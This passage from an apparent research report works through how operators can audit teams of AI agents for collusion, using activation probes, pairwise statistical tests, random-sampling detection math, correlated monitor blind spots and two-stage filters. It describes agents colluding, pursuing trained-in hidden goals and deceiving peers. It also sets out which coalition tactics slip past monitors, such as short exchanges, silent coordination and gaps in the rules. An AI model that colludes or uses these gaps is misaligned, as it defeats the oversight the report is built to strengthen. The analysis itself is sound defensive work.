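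A fairer test gives every agent the same brief and lets it choose whether to join. A probe trained on those choices can't use the brief to tell colluders from refusers, and it still separated them with an AUROC of 0.73 after the brief was removed. The activations therefore contain some information about the decision. However, the best version of the probe caught only 45 percent of attempts at a 1 percent false alarm rate, and more training examples did not help.

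The researchers also trained a collusive goal directly into some agents, so no prompt mentioned it. The probe trained on instructed colluders separated these agents almost perfectly from honest ones (AUROC 0.995), but at its original threshold it also flagged 21 to 28 percent of the harmless runs. The probe trained on choices flagged none of the harmless runs but caught only 14 percent of the runs with a trained-in goal.

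For an audit budget, the 86 percent is best read as the rate for finding agents that hold a collusive instruction, which is useful if an outsider has slipped one into an agent's input. For agents that decide to collude, 45 percent is the better guide, and even that figure comes from staged episodes. It is also much lower than the running example implies, where checking all 20 independent items with a catch rate of 0.8 on each would make detection practically certain. The probes checked every public message of every agent and still missed more than half of the attempts.

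### Searching for an unknown pair

An auditor usually doesn't know which agents to suspect, so it has to test every pair. A team of ten has 45 pairs, but a team of 1,000 has 499,500. If the auditor accepts a 5 percent chance of wrongly flagging each honest pair, it will flag about 25,000 pairs in the larger team by coincidence, even if no agents are colluding.

Suppose the auditor scores each pair of agents on how closely their behaviour matches, compared with what is normal for honest colleagues. The standard error is the typical size of chance variation in that score. To keep the risk of even one false accusation at 5 percent, the auditor can divide the 5 percent by the number of pairs and use the result as the risk allowed for each pair. This Bonferroni correction works even though the pairs overlap, because the chance of at least one error never exceeds the sum of the individual chances.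 If the scores follow a normal distribution, the required evidence is as follows.

| Agents | Pairs | Risk allowed per pair | Standard errors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.11% | 3.1 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.001% | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 0.00001% | 5.2 |

When a team grows from ten agents to 1,000, the number of pairs grows 11,100-fold, but the evidence threshold for each pair rises only from about 3.1 to about 5.2 standard errors. The tails of a normal distribution thin very quickly, roughly as e^(−z²/2) at z standard errors, so the threshold grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs.

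Reaching the higher threshold takes more observations, but not many times more. Suppose collusion shifts each observation of a pair by half a standard deviation and the auditor wants to catch 80 percent of colluding pairs. The auditor then needs ((z + 0.84) / 0.5)² observations per pair, where z is the threshold and 0.84 is the extra margin for an 80 percent catch rate. This is about 61 observations per pair in a team of ten and about 146 in a team of 1,000, or 2.4 times as many.

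The computation is harder to limit. If a language model uses 2,000 tokens to compare two agents, comparing every pair takes 90,000 tokens for ten agents and about a billion for 1,000. A simple program that compares timestamps or approvals can easily check half a million pairs. For a large team, it is therefore practical to search every pair for crude patterns, but not to have a capable model read every pair's messages together.

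The figure of 5.2 is optimistic for two reasons. First, it assumes that the auditor knows how honest pairs behave in one-in-ten-million cases, and nobody has that much data. Even with 3,894 non-colluding episodes, Mohsin and Rahman had only about four false alarms to set a threshold for a 0.1 percent rate. When they took a threshold set for a 1 percent rate on one task and applied it to another, the actual rate was 2.5 to 4 percent. Second, honest agents who share a job will also behave alike, so a search that ignores the division of labour will mostly flag them.

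Repeated testing also raises the risk of a false accusation. An auditor who accepts a 5 percent risk every day has a 79 percent chance of making at least one within 30 days, if the days are independent. Rose and colleagues avoid this by having the auditor keep a running ratio of how well collusion explains the data to how well honesty does. The ratio starts at 1 and is multiplied by each new observation's ratio. If the agents are honest, it does not tend to grow, and Ville's inequality caps at 5 percent the chance that it ever reaches 20. The auditor can therefore check the evidence every day without raising the overall risk. With 499,500 pairs, the threshold rises from 20 to about ten million. The guarantee depends on an accurate model of honest behaviour.

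Coalitions can also have more than two members. Rose and colleagues point out that no known test is best for every coalition size and strength of evidence. Mohsin and Rahman use a scan, which compares the average score inside a possible coalition C with the average outside it:

S(C) = (average inside − average outside) / √(1/k + 1/(n − k)),

where k is the size of the coalition and n the size of the team. For any given k, the highest value always comes from the k agents with the highest scores. The computer can therefore sort the agents once and try each size, instead of testing 2ⁿ groups. With scores of 3, 2.8, 0.1, 0 and −0.1, the top agent alone gives 2.1, the top two give 3.2 and the top three give 2.2, so the scan names the first two.

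In the committee experiment, the scan identified the exact coalition before the vote, although that probe mostly detected which agents held the brief. The shortcut also works only if each colluder looks suspicious individually. If two agents stand out only when compared with each other, as with the quick mutual approvals, the auditor has to go back to testing pairs.

### Large and small coalitions

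A large coalition usually has to send more messages, because it has more to coordinate and each new member has to learn the plan. Each message gives a monitor another chance to find evidence of collusion.

Every agent that hears about the plan might report it. If each has an independent 5 percent chance of doing so, the chance of at least one report is about 10 percent for two agents, 40 percent for ten and 92 percent for 50. But agents built on the same model may all make the same decision, in which case 50 of them offer little more protection than one. When Mohsin and Rahman let agents choose, 1,802 joined the scheme and 560 refused, so copies of the same model in different roles do sometimes make different choices. An agent that refuses may not tell an operator, but its refusal is still evidence if the channel is logged.

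Larger colluding groups are also easier to detect statistically. If each member's score is one standard deviation above normal and the scores vary independently, the average score of k members is √k standard errors above normal, which is 1.4 for two members and 3 for nine. An auditor with no suspects loses part of this gain, because there are far more possible groups of nine to check than pairs.

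Experiments give only limited support for the idea that bigger coalitions are easier to catch. With two of the scoring rules, the committee probe caught 82 to 95 percent of coalitions at every size from two to seven, and single colluders were the hardest to catch. This is a weak test of the argument about messages and informers, since a single agent holding the brief can trigger the alarm. The scan did worst on coalitions of seven, probably because few honest agents were left for comparison. All of these groups were much smaller than the coalition in the July 2026 incident.

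A small coalition can also do more damage than its size suggests if one of its members controls a shared resource. In a hospital task in *Colosseum*, agents had instructions to pursue hidden goals. Coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared supplies reliably achieved those goals, while coalitions of ordinary departments often failed.

Short attempts are hard to detect with nearly every method. Two agents that settle their plan with one message and one reply leave only two telling items, compared with 20 in the running example. If they act only once, no pattern can build up over 61 observations, let alone 146. An auditor then has to recognise one of the two messages or the action itself.

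Coalitions that need other agents to go along with them succeed less often when they stay quiet. Only 19 percent of the successful committee attempts were silent, meaning that no colluder had argued for the worse option in public. Together with the other totals, this implies that about 14 percent of silent attempts succeeded, compared with 78 percent of those with public support. A coalition that has to win a vote will therefore often expose itself, while a pair with permission to change the payment code doesn't need to persuade anyone.

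## Random sampling and the chance of a catch

With 1,000 random checks a day, the auditors in the running example catch the collusion attempt about 81 percent of the time in a team of ten agents, but only about 15 percent of the time in a team of 100. If items multiply as fast as in the pessimistic case, they catch it about 3 percent of the time.

### The formula

Random sampling gives every item the same chance of selection, whatever it contains. That chance is the coverage, f. A telling item exposes the attempt only if the auditor picks it and the monitor then recognises it, which happens with probability f·d, where d is the catch rate. It escapes with probability 1 − f·d. If the attempt leaves m telling items and each escapes independently of the others, they all escape with probability (1 − f·d)^m. The detection probability is therefore

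1 − (1 − f·d)^m.

In the team of ten, f is 0.1, d is 0.8 and m is 20, so each telling item has an 8 percent chance of exposing the attempt. The chance that none of the 20 exposes it is 0.92²⁰, or about 19 percent, so the chance of detection is about 81 percent.

This version treats each item as a separate coin toss. An auditor with exactly n checks for N items draws without replacement, so no item comes up twice. The number of telling items in the sample then follows a hypergeometric distribution, and the chance of missing the attempt is the sum, over every k from 0 to m, of

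[C(m, k) · C(N − m, n − k) / C(N, n)] · (1 − d)^k.

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The part in square brackets is the chance that exactly k telling items land in the sample, and (1 − d)^k is the chance that the monitor misses all of them. In the running example, the exact answer is about 0.02 percentage points higher than the simple one, so the simple formula is good enough.

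The difference matters for short logs. Suppose a log has 20 items, five of them telling, and the monitor recognises every telling item it reads. With ten checks, the simple formula gives a 96.9 percent chance of detection and the exact formula gives 98.4 percent. With 16 checks, detection is certain because only 15 items are harmless.

The selection has to be random because the formula does not apply, however high the coverage, if a coalition can predict which items the auditor will read. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), which proposes a scheme for auditing long-lived personal agents, randomises its audits for this reason and treats predictable audits as equivalent to no audit.

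### From telephone parts to uranium

In *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, Dodge and Romig (1929) wanted to protect buyers of telephone equipment from bad batches without testing every piece. They fixed the "Consumer's Risk", the chance of accepting a batch whose share of defective pieces is equal to the tolerable limit. In their example, batches contain 1,000 pieces, the limit is 5 percent and the risk is 10 percent. The inspector tests 130 pieces and accepts the batch if at most three are defective. Otherwise the inspector tests the rest.

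If the inspector allows no defects in the sample, Dodge and Romig's approximation for the risk reduces to (1 − n/N)^M, where M is the number of defective pieces in the batch. This is the collusion formula with a perfect catch rate. About 45 tests would then protect the buyer as well as 130. But an ordinary batch, with 1 percent defective, would fail about 36 percent of the time, and the inspector would test roughly 390 pieces per batch on average instead of 164. The factory therefore tolerates a few defects. An auditor looking for collusion can't tolerate any, because the sample may contain only one item that reveals it.

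According to *The Continuing Evolution of the Military Standard 105D Sampling System* (1982), the Second World War gave acceptance sampling a large boost because the armed forces needed assurance about the quality of their supplies. The wartime plans later developed into a military standard. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2020) covers batches inspected in isolation and still generally sets the consumer's risk at about 10 percent.

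Nuclear inspection is a closer match for collusion, because inspectors have to reckon with someone who is hiding something. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states have not diverted nuclear material from peaceful use. In a technical manual, the IAEA (1982) works through a fuel plant with 12,000 items holding 20 kilograms of uranium each. The inspectors want a 95 percent chance of noticing if 1,500 kilograms are missing. Removing that much means emptying 75 items. If β is the accepted chance of missing the theft and m the number of emptied items, the required sample is

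n = N(1 − β^(1/m)),

which comes to 470 items, or about 4 percent. One defective item in the sample counts as detection. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, describe the same measure: the probability of finding at least one defective item when enough are defective to yield a significant quantity of nuclear material. For plutonium, the IAEA's safeguards glossary puts that quantity at 8 kilograms.

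Spreading a theft over several parts of the plant does little to help the thief escape. The manual tests three ways of splitting the 1,500 kilograms among seven groups of items. In some groups the inspectors would miss the theft more than 80 percent of the time, but the chance of missing it everywhere stays between 4.3 and 4.9 percent because the chances for the separate groups multiply. When the manual treats the problem as a game in which the thief picks the arrangement that is hardest to detect and the inspectors prepare for it, the sample for the first group rises only from 470 to 479. Likewise, a coalition gains nothing by scattering the same number of telling items across a team that the auditor samples evenly.

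Factory and nuclear inspection scale differently as the population grows. Dodge and Romig's limit is a percentage, so a batch ten times as large may contain ten times as many bad pieces, and a sample of about the same size is about as likely to find one. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) also uses percentages. It proposes that auditors question researchers about work AI systems did for them, to check whether anyone still understands it. If 5 percent of the work would fail, 45 random audits give a 90 percent chance of finding at least one failure, and 90 audits give 99 percent, however much work the laboratory produces.

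The nuclear inspectors are looking for a fixed amount of missing uranium. If the plant held ten times as many items and the thief still emptied only 75, the inspectors would need about 4,700 checks instead of 470. An auditor of a growing agent team has the same problem because the coalition leaves 20 items that could expose it, whether the team produces 10,000 items that day or 100,000.

### A fixed budget in a larger team

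The table keeps the budget at 1,000 checks a day and the catch rate at 0.8, except in the last row, which gives the budget needed for a higher target.

| | 10 agents | 100 agents, linear growth | 100 agents, steep growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items per day | 10,000 | 100,000 | about 530,000 |
| Detection probability, 20 telling items | 81% | 15% | 3% |
| Detection probability, 2 telling items | 15% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
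| Detection probability, 1 telling item | 8% | 0.8% | 0.15% |
| Checks needed for 95% detection, 20 telling items | about 1,700 | about 17,400 | about 92,000 |

A tenfold increase in items cuts the chance of detection from 81 to 15 percent. The drop is less than tenfold because an auditor who covers 10 percent of the items often reads two or more telling ones and needs only one. Once detection is unlikely, the auditor rarely reads more than one telling item, so halving the coverage roughly halves the chance of detection.

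To find the budget that achieves a chosen detection probability P, the auditor can solve the formula for n:

n = (N/d) · (1 − (1 − P)^(1/m)).

With d = 1, this is the nuclear inspectors' formula. When m is fairly large, the required budget is close to −ln(1 − P) · N/(d·m), so it has to rise in proportion to N/m, the number of items per telling item. Keeping detection at 81 percent in the team of 100 therefore requires keeping coverage at 10 percent. If the coalition grew with the team and left 200 telling items instead of 20, the original 1,000 checks would still catch it about 80 percent of the time under linear growth. A fixed budget is therefore adequate against a conspiracy that spreads through the team as it grows, but poor against one that stays small.

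The number of telling items matters as much as the size of the team. With 10,000 items a day, an 81 percent chance of a catch takes 1,000 checks if the attempt leaves 20 telling items, about 1,900 if it leaves ten, 3,500 if it leaves five and 7,100 if it leaves two. If it leaves only one, no budget is enough, because reading every item once gives only an 80 percent chance.

With a single telling item, the detection probability can't exceed f·d. The auditor makes n blind checks among N items, so the average number of times they read and recognise the telling item is n·d/N, which equals f·d. The chance that this happens at least once can't be larger than that average. Reading some items twice doesn't raise the limit. At best, a second independent reading raises the chance of recognising a telling item from 80 to 96 percent, while using the same check on an unread item would raise it from zero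 to 80. For m telling items, the same argument caps detection at m·f·d.

The nuclear manual's example sets P at 95 percent, and the factory standard implies about 90. The IAEA's glossary gives a 50 percent probability of detecting gross defects as an example of how intensively inspectors might verify fresh fuel. A lower target for one activity can make sense where other checks could catch the same problems. An operator who relies on random sampling alone has less reason to accept 50 percent, and even less to accept 15.

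### Items, conversations, transcripts and time windows

So far each check has covered one item. If two messages reveal a plan only when someone reads them together, sampling single items will rarely catch it. At 5 percent coverage, each message has a 5 percent chance of being sampled, so the auditor samples both only 0.25 percent of the time. For three messages, such as the three that together revealed the rigged payment test, the chance is about one in 8,000. Even if all the messages are sampled, the monitor still has to notice that they belong together.

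Sampling whole conversations avoids this. If both messages are in the same conversation, an auditor who reads 5 percent of conversations in full will read both messages 5 percent of the time. That is twenty times as often, for the same amount of text.

The next table compares sampling units for a team of 100 agents that produces 100,000 items a day, each 500 tokens long. The auditor has the budget to read 5,000 items a day. For simplicity, the whole log divides into conversations of 20 items.

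| Sampling unit | Tokens per unit | Units read per day | Chance of reading two related messages together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single item | 500 | 5,000 of 100,000 | 0.25% |
| Conversation | 10,000 | 250 of 5,000 | 5% if both are in the same conversation |
| 15 minutes of the whole team | about 520,000 | about 5 of 96 | 5% if both fall in the same window |
| One agent's transcript | 500,000 | 5 of 100 | 5% if one agent's transcript contains both |
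| Two agents' transcripts | 1,000,000 | 2 or 3 of 4,950 pairs | about 0.05% if each transcript contains one |

Transcripts are expensive, but they help expose a coalition that talks privately, because an auditor can find the exchange in either the sender's or the recipient's transcript. A random sample of five transcripts out of 100 includes at least one from a pair of colluders 9.8 percent of the time.

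Random pairs of agents are a poor choice in a large team, because the day's audit covers only two or three of almost 5,000 pairs. Comparing all five of the day's transcripts together is better, because they contain ten pairs, which raises the chance of comparing the right two agents from 0.05 to 0.2 percent. But the monitor then has 2.5 million tokens to compare, and the chance is still tiny. Reading in pairs makes sense only when the auditor has some reason to suspect particular agents.

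Time windows are useful when the auditor does not know who is involved, because they include every agent's activity, but they are unsuitable for plans that unfold slowly. Two messages sent five minutes apart fall in the same 15-minute window two-thirds of the time. If the messages are several hours apart, they always fall in different windows, and the chance of sampling both is again about 0.25 percent. Longer windows can capture more widely spaced messages, but each uses more of the budget, so the auditor can sample fewer of them.

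All the larger units have the disadvantage of allowing fewer draws. When each telling item gives the attempt away by itself, spreading the checks out works better. With 5 percent coverage and a catch rate of 0.8, sampling single items exposes an attempt with 20 telling items 56 percent of the time. Sampling whole conversations exposes it only about 19 percent of the time if those items are spread evenly over four conversations, and 5 percent if they are all in one. The formula still works if m is the number of units that contain evidence and d is the chance of recognising the evidence in a whole unit. Plant-health inspectors have a similar problem with pests that gather in one part of a shipment, and NAPPO's *Risk Based Sampling*, a manual from the North American Plant Protection Organization, has a separate method for such cases.

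A mixed sample is a reasonable compromise for an auditor who doesn't know what kind of evidence to expect. If half the budget goes to single items and half to conversations, the single items alone catch the attempt that has 20 separate telling items about 33 percent of the time. The conversations include a given pair of related messages 2.5 percent of the time. Each figure is at least half of what the auditor would get by spending the whole budget on the right unit, and far above the result of spending it all on the wrong one.

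A unit can also follow the flow of information. In *BRA-Audit* (2026), a method for auditing teams of language models while they work, an auditor inspects one agent's output together with the earlier outputs that fed into it, back to the last points that passed an audit. If the output passes, it becomes a trusted starting point for later audits, so the more frequent the audits, the less each one has to cover. This suits a plan that passes from agent to agent. However, if an audit wrongly passes an output, later audits will trust it and won't check the outputs that led to it.

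### Misses that go together

The figure of 81 percent depends on the assumption that a monitor which misses the first telling item still has an 80 percent chance of recognising the next. Suppose instead that the monitor always recognises four schemes in five and never recognises the fifth, however often it looks. Its average catch rate is still 0.8, but its misses now all fall on the same attempts. If b is the share of schemes it can't recognise and d is its catch rate on the others, the detection probability becomes

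(1 − b) · [1 − (1 − f·d)^m].

No budget can lift this above 1 − b, which here is 80 percent.

| Coverage | Detection if misses are independent | Detection if one scheme in five is invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 1% | 14.8% | 14.6% |
| 10% | 81.1% | 70.3% |
| 25% | 98.8% | 79.7% |
| 100% | almost 100% | 80% |

At 1 percent coverage, the blind spot hardly matters. The monitor seldom reads more than one item that reveals the same attempt, so only its average catch rate counts. At 25 percent coverage, the blind spot accounts for nearly all the missed attempts. An operator with low coverage should therefore start by checking more items, while one who already checks a large share will gain more from finding out what kinds of evidence the monitor can't detect.

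Operators can test for blind spots with staged attempts. If a monitor had a 0.8 chance of catching each telling item it read, and its misses were independent, it would read all 20 telling items of an attempt and miss every one about once in a hundred trillion attempts. A single staged attempt in which the monitor reads 20 telling items and misses them all is therefore strong evidence against independence. The staged attempts need to differ in kind, since 50 versions of the same scheme would test for only one possible blind spot.

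Adding more monitors may help less than expected, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. Each model was wrong on 28 to 36 percent of the pairs. All nine were wrong together on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

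Kohli converts the overlap into a number of effective votes with a formula from survey statistics, k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 provide about 2.2 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. Human annotators had between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes across three such datasets.

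For an auditor, the 51 shared errors are more informative than the number of effective votes, because the auditor needs only one monitor to raise an alert, not a majority. Even if a pair counts as right whenever at least one model answers correctly, these nine models would get at most 94.9 percent of the pairs right. This shows that accuracy can remain limited even when the models come from competing companies. But the test concerned the meaning of sentences, where people also disagree, so the remaining 5 percent is not an estimate of how many collusion schemes would escape nine monitors.

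Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors overlap more among models that are accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models also shared errors with another kind of AI judge, including when the researchers switched to each vendor's higher tier. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one of these other judges. The study's data could not separate the possible causes, which include overlapping training and a habit of reading instructions too literally.

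*Incentive-Responsive Agents* combines several audit channels by multiplying their chances of missing a problem. Two channels that catch 80 and 50 percent of problems would together catch 1 − 0.2 × 0.5, or 90 percent. That holds only if the second channel also catches 50 percent of the problems that the first one misses. If it catches only problems that the first one also catches, the combined figure stays at 80 percent.

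In the IAEA manual's example, the nuclear inspectors' quick test always detects the loss of more than a fifth of an item's uranium but never detects a smaller loss, so more quick tests would not catch a thief who takes a little from each item. The inspectors therefore also use a different instrument to measure a second, smaller random sample precisely. A thief who takes at most a fifth of each item has to tamper with at least 375 items to collect 1,500 kilograms, and 96 precise measurements are enough for a 95 percent chance of including one of them. For an agent team, the second sample could examine evidence other than the wording of messages, such as the code or the time reviewers took over each approval.

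### What a clean sample proves

On most days the auditor will probably find nothing. If n independent checks find no bad items, the rule of three gives 3/n as the upper limit for the share of bad items, with 95 percent confidence. This limit is the share p at which a clean sample would have a one-in-twenty chance, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and drug-safety specialists use it when a trial has produced no cases of a side effect.

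If the monitor recognises every telling item it reads, 1,000 clean checks mean that the share of such items is probably below 0.3 percent. With a catch rate of 0.8, the limit rises to 3/(n·d), or 0.375 percent. That is 37 items out of 10,000, or 35 with the correction for sampling without replacement, so a clean day can't rule out an attempt that left 20. In the team of 100, the same percentage limit allows more than 370 telling items. The auditor can give the same assurance about percentages for both teams, but knows far less about whether a small coalition was at work in the larger one.

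The limit is also not an estimate of how common bad items are, since a small sample with no bad items gives a high limit simply because it is small. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make side effects that nobody has observed look more frequent than they are.

Clean days, when the audit finds nothing, are evidence that attempts are rare, but this evidence accumulates more slowly for a large team. Suppose the auditor has had 30 clean days in a row and assumes that each attempt begins and ends within a day. For the team of ten, with a detection probability of 81 percent, the auditor can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the daily chance of an attempt is below about 12 percent. For the team of 100, the limit is about 64 percent under linear growth. Under steep growth, the auditor can't set a limit, because even with an attempt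 every day, there would be about a 40 percent chance of finding nothing in 30 days.

An auditor with a prior estimate of the risk can instead use a clean sample to update it. If the estimate was a 1 percent chance of an attempt that day, a clean sample lowers it to about 0.2 percent in the team of ten, but only to about 0.85 percent in the team of 100 under linear growth.

Sampling can show with a known confidence that infestation is below a specified level, but it can never prove that a pest is absent, according to the plant-health organization NAPPO. The required confidence depends on what is at stake. It is commonly 99 percent for plants that will be planted, and 80 to 95 percent for fruit, vegetables and cut flowers. An operator could likewise demand more confidence for agents that can move money than for agents that write test reports.

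All these limits apply only to schemes the monitor can recognise. For medical trials that report no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. If the monitor cannot recognise one in five schemes, a year of clean samples is no evidence that those schemes are absent, because the samples would have been clean either way.

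## Filters and targeted checks

Random sampling uses almost all of its checks on harmless items. A filter is a quick check that covers every item and passes only the suspicious ones to a more thorough monitor. With a good filter, a budget equivalent to 1,000 thorough checks a day could catch nearly every collusion attempt in the running example's team of 100 agents, where random sampling catches about 15 percent. This works only if the filter detects some trace of the attempt and the coalition can't predict what the filter will miss.

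### The cost and catch rate of two stages

Suppose the quick check costs c₁ per item, the thorough check costs c₂, and the filter passes on a share s of all items. The average cost per item is then

c₁ + s·c₂.

A telling item exposes the attempt only if the filter passes it on and the monitor then recognises it. If the filter passes on a share d₁ of telling items, the monitor recognises a share d₂ of those it reads, and the two stages miss items independently, the combined catch rate is d₁·d₂. This can't be higher than d₂, the monitor's own catch rate, but the filter still helps because it lets the system cover every item.

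The team of 100 produces 100,000 items a day under linear growth. If a quick check takes 1/200 of the effort of a thorough one, screening everything uses half the budget, and the other half covers 500 thorough checks. Suppose the 500 items chosen for thorough checks include half of the telling ones. An attempt that leaves one telling item then has a 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 percent, chance of being caught, instead of 0.8 percent, and an attempt that leaves 20 is almost always caught.

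Even a poor filter can be useful. If it passes on only one telling item in ten, it still detects an attempt with 20 such items 81 percent of the time, the same rate as random sampling in the team of ten. A filter's value depends on how much more often it passes on telling items than harmless ones. A filter that passes on 0.5 percent of both detects the same attempt only 8 percent of the time, which is worse than random sampling because screening used up half the budget.

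The near-certain detection of an attempt with 20 telling items is a best case, because it assumes that the filter's misses are independent.

The two stages can also make the same mistakes. *Agentic Security* (2026), a study of AI tools for authorised break-in tests, gives an example in which 5 percent of findings are real. The first stage catches 90 percent of the real findings and flags 30 percent of the others. The second catches 85 percent of the real findings it receives and flags 10 percent of the others. For every 100 findings, the first stage alone raises about 33 alerts, of which 14 percent are real. Using both stages reduces this to about seven alerts, of which 57 percent are real, but the share of real findings caught drops from 90 to 76.5 percent.

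If the second stage repeats the first one's errors, it removes no false alarms. Shared misses are less of a problem here, because an item that the first stage drops never reaches the second. If the second stage's misses included all of the first stage's, the combined catch rate would be 85 percent instead of 76.5 percent. *Agentic Security* recommends a second stage that comes from another provider or uses a different kind of evidence, and it treats two prompts to the same model as a single detector.

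Some filters forward uncertain cases instead of the most suspicious ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) tests this with a probe that forwards cases to a language model, which uses more compute. Beyond a certain point, forwarding more cases increased the number of errors, presumably because the language model was overruling the probe's correct decisions. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) reports the opposite problem, a filter that was confidently wrong about disguised inputs and forwarded only 6 percent of them. Widening the range of scores that counted as uncertain raised this to 55 percent and improved a combined measure of catches and false alarms by 33 points on a 100-point scale. Forwarding only uncertain cases is risky when checking for collusion, since a filter may confidently classify a well-worded plan as harmless.

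### What developers pay for their filters

Anthropic's filters for blocking help with weapons of mass destruction offer a check on the cost formula. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the first stage costs about a third as much as the second and passes on about 10 percent of traffic. The formula gives a total of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the cost of running the second stage on everything. The first stage accounts for 77 percent of that total, the same share that the paper reports.

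Most of the money goes on the cheap first stage, because it reads everything. Halving the share it passes on would save about 12 percent of the total cost, while halving the first stage's price would save 38 percent. Anthropic next replaced the first stage with a probe, which costs almost nothing because it reuses activations the model has already computed.

| Version | Extra computing cost | Refusals of harmless requests |
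|---|---|---|
| First generation | 23.7% | 0.38% |
| One monitor reads requests and answers together | about 36% | not given |
| Cheap filter in front of that monitor | about 7% | not given |
| Probe as the filter | about 1% | 0.05% |

The first-generation system comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), and its compute overhead and the final figures come from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The two middle figures are rough estimates that apply the reported ratios to the original 23.7 percent. They are rough partly because Anthropic measured different versions on different models. The filter accounts for only part of the drop from 36 to 7 percent. Newer models and better software alone cut the second stage's compute to a third, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the filter, compared with the 2.3 predicted by the formula.

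The savings did not obviously weaken the system. Paid testers found serious weaknesses at a rate of about 0.009 per thousand attempts both with and without the cheap filter, but those rates rest on only five and two discoveries. Monitoring collusion will probably cost more than the 1 percent, because these filters read only one conversation at a time. Even reading requests and answers together raised the system's cost by half, as the second row of the table shows.

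### A filter for agents' actions

Purdue University researchers Zhang, Yang and Xu built a filter that checks agents' actions against fixed rules, which consume no tokens (*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, 2026). A single-event rule checks only the action an agent is about to take, such as a file edit or a command that contains certain words. A sequence rule also checks earlier records from the same transcript, so it can fire when an agent tries to send data out after reading something sensitive.

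When a rule fires, a language model reads the action along with the agent's recent history and the task description. It rates the action benign, suspicious or malicious before the action is executed. One malicious rating or three suspicious ones flag the run.

Another copy of the same model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrote most of the rules. The researchers started with a single rule that selected every action that changed something or sent information out. In each round, the model saw examples of harmful runs that the system had missed and harmless runs that it had flagged, and proposed new rules and new instructions for the auditor. The researchers kept a revision only if it increased

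J = TPR − FPR − λ·C/C₀.

TPR is the share of harmful runs flagged, FPR is the share of harmless runs flagged, C is the number of audit tokens per run, and C₀ is its starting value. With λ at 0.1, halving C counted as much as a gain of five percentage points in TPR. Five rounds on 80 runs raised J from 0.325 to 0.829.

This objective gives a percentage point of detection the same weight as a percentage point of false alarms. That is reasonable when half of the runs are harmful, as they were in this training set. If only one run in 1,000 were harmful, then over 100,000 runs an extra point of false alarms would add about 1,000 false alarms, while an extra point of detection would catch one more harmful run. An operator would then need to give false alarms much more weight.

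The final test used 149 recorded runs, 81 of them harmful, from a benchmark in which agents do office tasks and chat with simulated colleagues. The researchers kept only runs where an automatic check and a language model agreed on whether the run was harmful, which may have removed some of the hardest cases.

| | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
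| Audit of every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Filter before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Filter after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned filter cut audits by 71 percent and lowered detection by about nine percentage points, from 66 harmful runs with the full audit to 59 with the filtered one. The full audit caught ten runs that the filtered one missed, and the filtered one caught three that the full audit missed. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 9 percent of the time. The untuned filter selected almost three times as many actions as the tuned one but caught half as many harmful runs, so the auditor's instructions probably mattered a lot.

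The filter caused five of the ten misses. In two, the log identified a browser click only by an element number, so no rule could be matched against what the agent had clicked. In the other three, the rules did not cover a software upgrade, a call from a Python program and a final report. Better logs would help with the clicks, and broader rules would help with the rest. In the remaining five missed runs, the auditor read the relevant actions but judged them too mildly or gave too few suspicious verdicts.

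The full audit's advantage seems to come from the rule about three suspicious verdicts. A system that reads more actions has more chances to reach three. Without that rule, the full audit catches 61.7 percent of harmful runs and the filtered audit catches 63.0 percent.

Zhang and colleagues also counted a detection whenever the model's provider refused to process a request because the transcript contained harmful material. Fourteen of the filter's 59 catches depend entirely on these refusals. Without them, the detection rate would be at least 55.6 percent. Stopping an agent after a refusal is a sensible precaution, but a refusal doesn't show that the monitor identified what was wrong.

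The false alarm rate varied widely, from 7.5 percent on the training runs to 24.2 percent on a separate validation set and 5.9 percent in the final test. The sets were small, with eight false alarms among 33 harmless validation runs and four among 68 test runs. The validation set also contained harmless runs that repeatedly drew suspicious verdicts, yet most of its tasks had appeared in training, so it should have been the easier set. An operator who had seen only one of these results could expect four times as many false alarms as the system would produce, or only a quarter as many.

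Zhang and colleagues also simulated two agent teams. In one, an outside agent tried to get the team to reveal a secret key. In the other, a compromised agent tried to persuade another agent to destroy a data store by claiming this was maintenance. Each case included ten attacks and ten harmless runs. The system caught every attack and raised no false alarms, with or without the filter. The filter reduced token use by 82 percent in the first case and 86 percent in the second.

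Those savings depend on how rarely harmless work triggers the filter. It fired once across the ten harmless runs in the first case and never in the second, but a real team does legitimate maintenance and handles real keys, which could trigger it more often. In both cases, one agent deceived others that had not agreed to any plan. The sequence rules also work within one transcript, so they could miss a scheme whose steps are spread across several agents' records.

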